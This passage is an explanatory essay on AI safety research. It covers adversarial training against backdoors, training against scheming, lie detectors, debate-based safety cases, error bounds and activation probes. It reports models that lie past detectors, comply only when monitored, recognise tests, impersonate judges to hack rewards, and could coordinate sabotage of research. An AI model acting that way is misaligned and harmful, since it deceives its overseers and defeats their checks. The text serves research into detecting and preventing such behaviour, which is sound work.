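If the factors will appear in one conversation in a million, and the overseer thinks the model would misbehave in half of those, the estimated risk is one in two million per conversation. A situation that can't arise adds nothing to the risk, so the adversary gains nothing by proposing one.

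The second probability is hard to estimate because nobody can show the model the factors and see what it does. The overseer has to estimate it from the model's internals, and Hubinger expects success to depend heavily on whether the tools for this are good enough and whether the model can deceive those tools.

Christiano has given a reason for some hope. Deliberate harm takes intelligence, and a part of a model can become intelligent only if the model uses it during training. The parts that would cause deliberate harm should therefore also be active on the training data, where researchers can examine them.

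Another relaxation already works on language models. In *latent adversarial training*, the adversary changes the model's internal activity directly, so it needs no trigger. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies this to statements that express undesirable traits. The researchers search for changes to the model's internal activity that make it agree with a statement, then train it to disagree despite those changes. If θ stands for the model's parameters, h for its internal activity and δ for the adversary's change, training looks for the θ that minimises:

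`the largest value of loss(θ, h + δ) over all permitted changes δ`

Researchers normally limit the size of δ. Without a limit, the adversary could force even a good model to produce any output, which would violate Christiano's first condition.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) tested the method on models with backdoors. The researchers knew roughly what harmful behaviour each backdoor produced but not what triggered it. Ordinary training on preferred answers strengthened one backdoor. The latent adversarial version was very successful in every case, and there was no substantial evidence that it made the models worse when the trigger was absent.

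This is a good answer to the problem of unknown triggers, at least for planted backdoors. But the researchers still needed examples of roughly the right kind of harmful behaviour, which developers may not have if they don't know what a model might lie about.

### Training against deception

Developers can also train models directly against deception. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports an experiment with Apollo Research on the models o3 and o4-mini. The researchers taught both to read and reason about a set of rules before acting. The rules forbade covert actions, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task, and required the models to report any violations.

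The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. These are averages across more than 180 test environments, which other researchers designed to differ from the training environments. On conversations that resembled real use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the smaller improvement on more ordinary conversations is worrying.

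A lie detector can reduce the human work needed to train a model against deception, because people need to check only the answers it flags. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied whether such training makes models honest or just teaches them to fool the detector. They gave small language models background facts, such as a report that an app had shown unsuitable content to children, and a question about them. The detector used the model's internal activity to identify lies. A truthful answer earned a reward of 1, a detected lie −1, and an undetected lie 2.

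If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies without adapting to the detector earns on average:

`2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t`

When t is above one third, this is less than the reward of 1 the model would get for telling the truth. A detector that catches more than half of all lies should therefore make honesty earn more reward than lying, unless the model can learn which lies the detector misses.

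The models did learn this. One model trained with a detector that caught 57% of the lies in the original data ended up lying in 93% of its answers, while a model trained the same way with a detector that caught 95% lied in only 8%.

The training method also affected how often models lied. Models trained on fixed pairs of answers, which gave them less chance to experiment, lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors. A strong penalty for moving away from an honest starting model brought lying close to zero, even when the detector caught only about 70% of lies. With a weak penalty, about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed.

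These results give developers practical ways to make models more honest, but a model that lies 8% of the time is still far too unreliable for irreversible decisions. Cundy and Gleave are unsure whether the approach would work for much larger models. Detectors tend to be more accurate on larger models, but larger models may need fewer examples to learn to evade them.

### Learning to recognise the attack

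The main danger of adversarial training is that a model may learn to recognise the attacks and behave well only against them. The Redwood team suspected that this explained much of its classifier's improvement. The classifier may have learned to spot signs of the contractors' rewrites and flag such text more readily, without becoming more reliable elsewhere.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them. Adversarial training left the backdoors in place and taught the models to hide the bad behaviour better. But other researchers have found that models built to misbehave often stop doing so after unrelated training.

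OpenAI also found that its models recognised tests more often after the training against covert actions. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being in a test from a model's reasoning, and rarer when they added such remarks. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore have come from recognising tests, and an outside observer cannot tell whether a model has stopped scheming or has learned to hide it.

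In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) show how training could make this problem worse. They first gave Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, several traits that ordinary training might plausibly produce: a drive to help as many people as possible over time, a tendency to treat rules as a means to an end, and knowledge of how monitoring works. They then trained it in three simulated jobs, each with a company rule that made it less helpful to some users. A file showed the model whether anyone was monitoring the session.

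The researchers rewarded the model for following the rule and doing its task well, but trained it only in monitored sessions. A model that always followed the rule would therefore earn the same reward as one that followed it only when monitored. The table shows how much more often the model followed the rule when someone was monitoring it.

| Company rule | Gap before training | Gap after training |
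|---|---|---|
| Recommend the paid plan even if the free one suits the customer | 10 points | 95 points |
| Skip the code checks for users who don't pay | 1 point | 61 points |
| Withhold full answers on sensitive topics | 18 points | 43 points |

After this training, the model's reasoning mentioned monitoring as a reason to comply in at least 92% of monitored sessions, up from 2–26%. The gap also appeared when the researchers moved a model trained in one job to another. It didn't carry over to an independent test in which the model summarised a recommendation that it be replaced. The model misreported that recommendation 13% of the time before the reward training and between 4.5% and 11% of the time after it.

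The reward alone didn't cause the gap in two of the three jobs, where a version without the implanted traits showed no gap after the same training. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues also chose traits they expected to lead to this behaviour, and in some runs the gap had begun to shrink by the end of the short training. The full pattern appeared in one other model but not in the Nemotron models they tried. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding good behaviour under monitoring can strengthen a tendency to behave well only when monitored, not that ordinary training will usually produce a schemer.

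The Redwood team's answer to this danger was to retrain much more often. If the model learns to spot one kind of attack, that attack stops working, and the adversary has to make its attacks look more like ordinary cases. Eventually the attacks should have no telltale signs left for the model to spot. But this works only if the adversary can keep up with the model, and the team expected the problem to persist even with far more advanced AI.

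Developers could also trick a deceptive model into believing that it is in real use, so that it reveals itself. *Latent Adversarial Training* suggests looking for inputs that would do this. Developers could instead try to keep the model from using any information about whether it is being tested. According to *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), this can disable any trigger that works by signalling real use, even if nobody knows what the trigger is. In experiments, the method suppressed the triggered behaviour in some models, but in others it came back under stronger pressure.

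Hiding these signals wouldn't disable triggers that are unrelated to whether the model is being tested. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 models that had learned to write insecure code for teaching purposes. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class.

If a model really can't distinguish training from use, it has to gamble. Hubinger considers a model that wants to misbehave at least once in use without getting caught in training. Suppose it makes m decisions in training and n in use, behaves well with probability p each time, and gets retrained if it misbehaves even once in training. Its chance of success is:

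`p^m × (1 − p^n)`

The model's chance of success is highest when p^n equals m/(m + n). That maximum is 25% if the model makes as many decisions in training as in use, about 0.4% if it makes a hundred times as many in training, and about 95% if it makes only a hundredth as many. A popular product may make hundreds of millions of decisions a day, so even perfect disguise protects it only weakly unless developers can check an enormous number of training decisions.

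Another reply is to keep some attacks and detectors out of training. A model can't learn to evade a detector that never affects its training, so Cundy and Gleave recommend using a separate detector to check whether the model has adapted to the one used in training. But if developers keep retraining the model until it passes the separate check, they are in effect training against both.

For this reason, Christiano has suggested that developers may not want to train a model on every failure they find. Unless they have great confidence in their methods, he thinks they should treat a potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project. Otherwise, they may remove only the failures they can understand and leave the rest.

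## Building a safety case on an AI that is honest most of the time

Training and testing can make failures rarer, but neither can show that none remain. Developers may still be able to argue that a particular deployment would be safe despite the remaining failures. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI that does research inside an AI company. They assume that people can't check most of its work directly and that it might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results.

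Such an agent was hypothetical then. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that search the literature, propose a fix for an alignment failure such as sycophancy, and train a model to test the fix. The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

The sketch makes four claims:

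1. Debate training has converged, so the AI plays the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An AI that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. Online training keeps the error rate in use below ε, which is slightly higher than ε′.
4. The setting can tolerate an error rate of ε.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so ε counts sincere mistakes as well as lies. Correctness is easier to grade than honesty in the usual sense, but harder to achieve. UK AISI hopes a formal definition of honesty would let researchers relax some of the conditions debate needs.

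### Has debate training converged?

In debate, one copy of a model answers a question and another tries to convince a judge that the answer is wrong. The judge's verdict determines both copies' rewards. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent objects that one function returns the wrong value, and the two argue until they disagree only about which version of a library the company uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

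Training has converged when neither copy could do much better by playing differently. Developers can see when scores stop rising, but that can also happen because the models are stuck with mediocre strategies or are deliberately avoiding better ones. Jang and colleagues found that, when they know enough about their training, current frontier models sometimes reason about suppressing their exploration. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing the copy that answers and training its opponent further. If the opponent can't lower the frozen copy's score, that copy probably wasn't holding back, unless the opponent was.

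The most encouraging experiment is by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on maths problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge and no answer key. Without an opponent to debate, the model learned to fool the judge. Late in training, nearly all its answers contained remarks that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and its accuracy had fallen from a peak of 72.6%. With an opponent, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the 72.6% peak.

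Play also seemed to settle about 40% of the way through training, after which later versions of each player no longer consistently beat earlier ones. This is useful evidence of convergence, but the models settled at a lower accuracy than training with an answer key could achieve. The researchers also had to limit the length of the opponent's criticism, because in early experiments without a limit, the opponent won almost every debate by writing at length.

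Theory offers less support for this claim. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on oversight should focus on learning, because knowing that a debate could certify an answer doesn't tell developers how to train a model to find it. Resolution, a research organisation that Irving and others from UK AISI helped to found in 2026, notes that convergence guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. It doesn't aim to prove such guarantees itself, so developers will probably have to rely on experiments.

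### Does good play produce correct answers?

A debate follows only one line of argument. Buhl and colleagues compare it with an imaginary procedure, far too large to run, that explores every argument and counterargument and has a judge assess each line. They suppose that this procedure would nearly always find the truth, and hope that a single debate between strong debaters would reach the same result. Similarly, one game of Go is evidence of which player is better, although it follows only one path through the possible moves.

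The main obstacle is the *obfuscated argument*, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find. Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime and splits this into ten smaller claims, each that a certain range contains no factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but neither can find a factor. The opponent can't say which of the smaller claims is false, so it loses in older forms of debate.

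In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, the opponent can give each of the ten parts a 10% chance of being false, without having to find the flaw. The first debater must then pick a part and say whether that probability is too high or too low. It gains little from this, because it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

However, an honest debater can now lose if its conclusion depends on every part being right. The method therefore works only for *stable* arguments, in which small doubts about the parts cast little doubt on the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, it would still be true that most studies support the drug even if nearly a sixth of all the studies turned out to be seriously flawed. If an argument is unstable, the opponent can defeat it even when it is correct, which makes the AI less useful but not less safe.

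Brown-Cohen and colleagues have corrected an error in the main theorem of the paper's first version. They now prove that debaters who have converged will answer more than 95% of questions correctly if the AI can answer every part of its own argument and the argument is stable. With the degree of stability in the drug example and three levels of sub-questions, each condition may fail for only about one question in 25,000. That is very demanding, especially since UK AISI expects most real problems to include an unstable step. But if the AI can't construct suitable arguments, its average reward falls below a known threshold, so developers would at least find out.

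Irving remains cautious about the method he helped to design. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that researchers still have no good solution to obfuscated arguments. He also said that current models' accuracy decays after only a couple of turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can debate for hours.

The judges also have to be right about the small questions that remain. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology before and after they read a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. The researchers had made the task harder by arranging for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about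 the topic.

Buhl and colleagues plan to use an AI that imitates human judges, because training needs far more verdicts than people can give. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped AI judges much less consistently than human judges. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may have been due to chance. According to Kenton and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate without further training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

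Even a good judge who sees only one part of an argument can miss an inconsistency between its parts. A debater might use a word in one sense in one part and in another sense elsewhere, so that each part is true but the conclusion is false. Some forms of debate penalize this kind of inconsistency, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version doesn't.

### What the remaining errors cost

During deployment, models debate every answer and action, and the developers retrain the AI every k decisions under the same rules as before. As before, ρ is the most that one decision can lose, T is the number of decisions, and the bound on total regret is:

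`O(ρk√T + ρε′T)`

The first term covers mistakes that training later corrects, and the second covers mistakes that the judge rewards. If the judge rewards a mistake in 1% of decisions, every hundred further decisions can add as much as ρ to the total loss, however long the AI has been learning.

The table shows both terms for ρ = $1, k = 100 and ε′ = 1%, leaving out the hidden constant.

| Decisions | Loss while learning | Loss from uncorrected errors |
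|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 10 billion | $10 million | $100 million |

The terms are equal when T is (k/ε′)², which here is 100 million decisions. Beyond that point, developers gain more from better judging than from faster retraining. A company might accept the uncorrected errors if each decision earns it more than a cent. But it would be unwise to accept them if they add up to harm that money can't repair, such as a body of false research that later safety decisions depend on.

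### How many bad actions would do serious harm?

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that the AI may be scheming and that each remaining error may be the most harmful action the judge wouldn't catch. They use Z for the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. In research, a bad action might be faking data, running a misleading experiment or hiding a bug in the code.

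Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions in a twelve-hour run, its error rate is 1%, and it would need 30 bad actions to sabotage the research. It will make ten errors per run on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about one in five million. At two runs a day, that would happen about once in 6,600 years.

But an error rate of 1% is also compatible with an AI that makes no errors in two runs out of three and exactly 30 in the other. It would sabotage the research every day and a half on average. If errors may be coordinated, the only general limit comes from Markov's inequality, which holds however the errors are distributed:

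`P(30 or more errors) ≤ average number of errors / 30 = 10/30 = 1/3`

To lower this limit to one in a million, developers would need an error rate of about one in 33 million. Making runs somewhat shorter doesn't help much. With 100 actions per run, the limit falls to one in 30, but the same work takes ten times as many runs. The limit drops to zero only when a run has fewer than 30 actions, because the AI then can't take enough bad actions. This assumes that errors from separate runs can't combine. Buhl and colleagues warn that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating, because they reason alike.

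Uncertainty about ε matters even if the errors are independent. Suppose the developers think the error rate is 95% likely to be 1% and 5% likely to be 5%. At 5%, the AI would make about 50 errors per run and almost certainly reach the 30 needed for sabotage. The chance of sabotage is then about 5%, almost entirely because ε might be 5%.

Z is also hard to estimate and may be much lower than 30. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* mentions that a method could pass an automated review by secretly using benchmark data. A single such trick could invalidate a paper's main result. Online training may also lower Z over time by making the AI more capable.

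To make sabotage harder, Buhl and colleagues have a separately trained checker debate each finished paper several times, and the operators use the paper only if it passes every time. If a checker misses a false paper 10% of the time, three independent checks will all miss it 0.1% of the time. Shared mistakes would make the extra checks less useful. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three AI judges was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Repeated checks also reject more good work. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of sound papers, ten independent checks will reject about 40%.

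### Making a deployment low-stakes

Developers can also change the setting instead of the AI. Limiting what a single decision can do lowers ρ, which lowers both terms of the regret bound. For example, a company could let an AI spend up to $100 without approval instead of $10,000. A person then has to approve larger purchases, and must understand them well enough to refuse a bad one. The company also needs to limit total spending, or the AI could split one large purchase into a hundred small ones.

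Faster correction lowers k. Retraining after every 10 decisions instead of every 100 makes the first term of the bound ten times smaller but leaves the second unchanged. More frequent retraining takes more computation and gives the judges less time to see how each decision turned out. Correcting a model through debate also takes a lot of computation. Kenton and colleagues needed more training steps to reach peak accuracy with an opponent than without one.

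Isolation and resets limit how far a mistake can spread and how many bad actions an AI can combine. But an AI in an offline datacentre can't look up a new paper or test its work with real users. If a project takes longer than one run, people have to carry notes into the next, and the AI could use those notes to influence its later copies. The AI's reports also still reach the staff, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even an honest debate can reveal information that its operators wouldn't want disclosed.

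Making steps reversible or taking them in stages gives people time to notice a mistake. The administrator who asked about last night's backup could test it and keep the old servers for another month before wiping them, though the company would have to pay for the extra storage. A developer could release an update to 1% of users first, which would delay the benefits for everyone else. A trial like this reveals only faults that appear early and on a small scale, and an AI that recognised it as a trial could behave well until the full release. Some steps, such as publishing a secret, can't be reversed.

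These restrictions make an AI less useful, so developers will be tempted to relax them as it improves. Buhl and colleagues doubt that the most dangerous superhuman systems will be deployed in low-stakes settings. They hope that earlier systems used under careful conditions can do much of the alignment research needed to make the later ones safe.

### Detecting high-stakes interactions

Developers could reserve the most burdensome precautions for high-stakes cases if they could identify those cases in advance. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on Llama-3.3-70B. Because the model produces this activity anyway, a probe needs only about a millionth of the computation that a separate language model would need to read the same text.

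The researchers trained the probes on invented messages and tested them on other material, including medical records and conversations with chatbots. Given a random high-stakes example and a random low-stakes one, the best probes scored the high-stakes one higher about 91% of the time.

However, false alarms are a problem when high-stakes cases are rare. At a threshold where 1% of low-stakes cases set off an alarm, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. If 1,000 messages in a million were high-stakes, the probe would flag about 10,400 messages, of which only 430 would be high-stakes, and it would miss the other 570.

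McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter and having a larger model or a person examine the cases the probes flag. The filter can have a lower threshold because a false alarm leads only to some extra checking. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the actual deployment made the probes noticeably more accurate.

Superficial features of a message could mislead the probes. One probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes because of the word "emergency". A dangerous request scored lower when it followed a request for a holiday itinerary. The tests also left out examples whose stakes were ambiguous, so accuracy may be lower in ordinary use.

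A probe can't detect stakes that depend on facts outside the conversation. A request for a stock price looks routine, but at a trading firm a lot may depend on the answer. A probe would miss the stakes of the question about the backup for the same reason.

McKenzie and colleagues also checked whether Llama deceived more often when the stakes were higher. It did in one set of tests about lying and in tests of deliberate underperformance, but role-playing tests and the MASK benchmark showed no clear trend. When the model could tell an auditor about a possible rule violation, it deceived less as the stakes rose, perhaps because it was more willing to report serious violations.

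These results give developers no general rule for predicting whether the model will lie in the cases a probe flags. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that future probes might target situations that are high-stakes for the AI itself, which could help catch a scheming AI.

### Choosing among several proposals

Buhl and colleagues suggest two ways to extend their argument to settings where a single bad action could be disastrous. One is to have the AI propose several actions, check them through debate and carry out only one. A bad proposal does no harm if the check catches it, so some mistakes that would have been permanent can be corrected.

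If 1% of proposals are bad and the errors are independent, ten proposals will almost certainly include a good one, but it may be hard to recognise. If a check catches 90% of bad proposals and accepts all the good ones, a random choice among the accepted proposals will be bad about 0.1% of the time, however many there are. To do better, the judge has to rank them. But if the worst proposals are also the most persuasive, the highest-ranked of 100 unchecked proposals will be bad 63% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the 100 is bad.

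Kenton and colleagues found some evidence of this danger. The model learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. They were training a model rather than choosing a single action, but a judge that ranks proposals could have the same weakness. An AI could also have a fault that affects every proposal in a particular case, leaving no good one to choose. Buhl and colleagues themselves expect selection to solve only part of the problem.

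### From a low error rate to full alignment

They also suggest that evidence for a low error rate may support a stronger conclusion. If a theorem showed that an AI was wrong at most ε of the time, they would put significant weight on its being fully aligned, or at least not egregiously misaligned. Developers might also be able to reuse their methods for detecting exploration hacking to find situations in which a model would behave differently, which could help them build realistic tests for high-stakes settings.

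One of Kenton and colleagues' experiments gives this some support. They instructed the model to give wrong answers and then trained it through debate as before. It learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as a model that wasn't given it, apparently because solving the problems was the easier way to win. However, the researchers call this a fairly mild test. A written instruction is probably easier to train away than a goal the model has learned, particularly one it acts on only when a lot is at stake.

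Irving is less confident about generalisation than many researchers at AI companies. He told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a DeepMind model that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After the team trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. More capable models may generalise better, but Irving thinks developers rely on this too much.

Buhl and colleagues also suggest that judges may miss mostly minor errors, so the errors that survive training do little harm. Suppose an AI starts with 900 minor bad habits and 100 severe ones, and training removes every habit the judges notice. If the judges miss 10% of the minor habits and 1% of the severe ones, 90 minor habits and one severe one will remain. That may be good enough in a low-stakes setting, but the one severe habit could still be disastrous in a high-stakes setting.

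The suggestion is plausible when the action is visibly harmful, since a command that deletes a database should attract more attention than a clumsy sentence. It is less plausible when the harm depends on what someone does later, as with the false report about a backup.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a reason to expect the opposite in safety research. Training an AI to win human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch, and some of these are also among the most serious. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the papers were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. If they all rest on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is 10%. A reviewer could check each paper carefully and still overlook the shared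 assumption, even if the AI that wrote them did not intend to deceive anyone.

Researchers could measure how often judges miss severe errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes an exercise in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI help. Recording which errors the second team missed, and how serious each one was, would show whether the errors judges miss are mostly minor.
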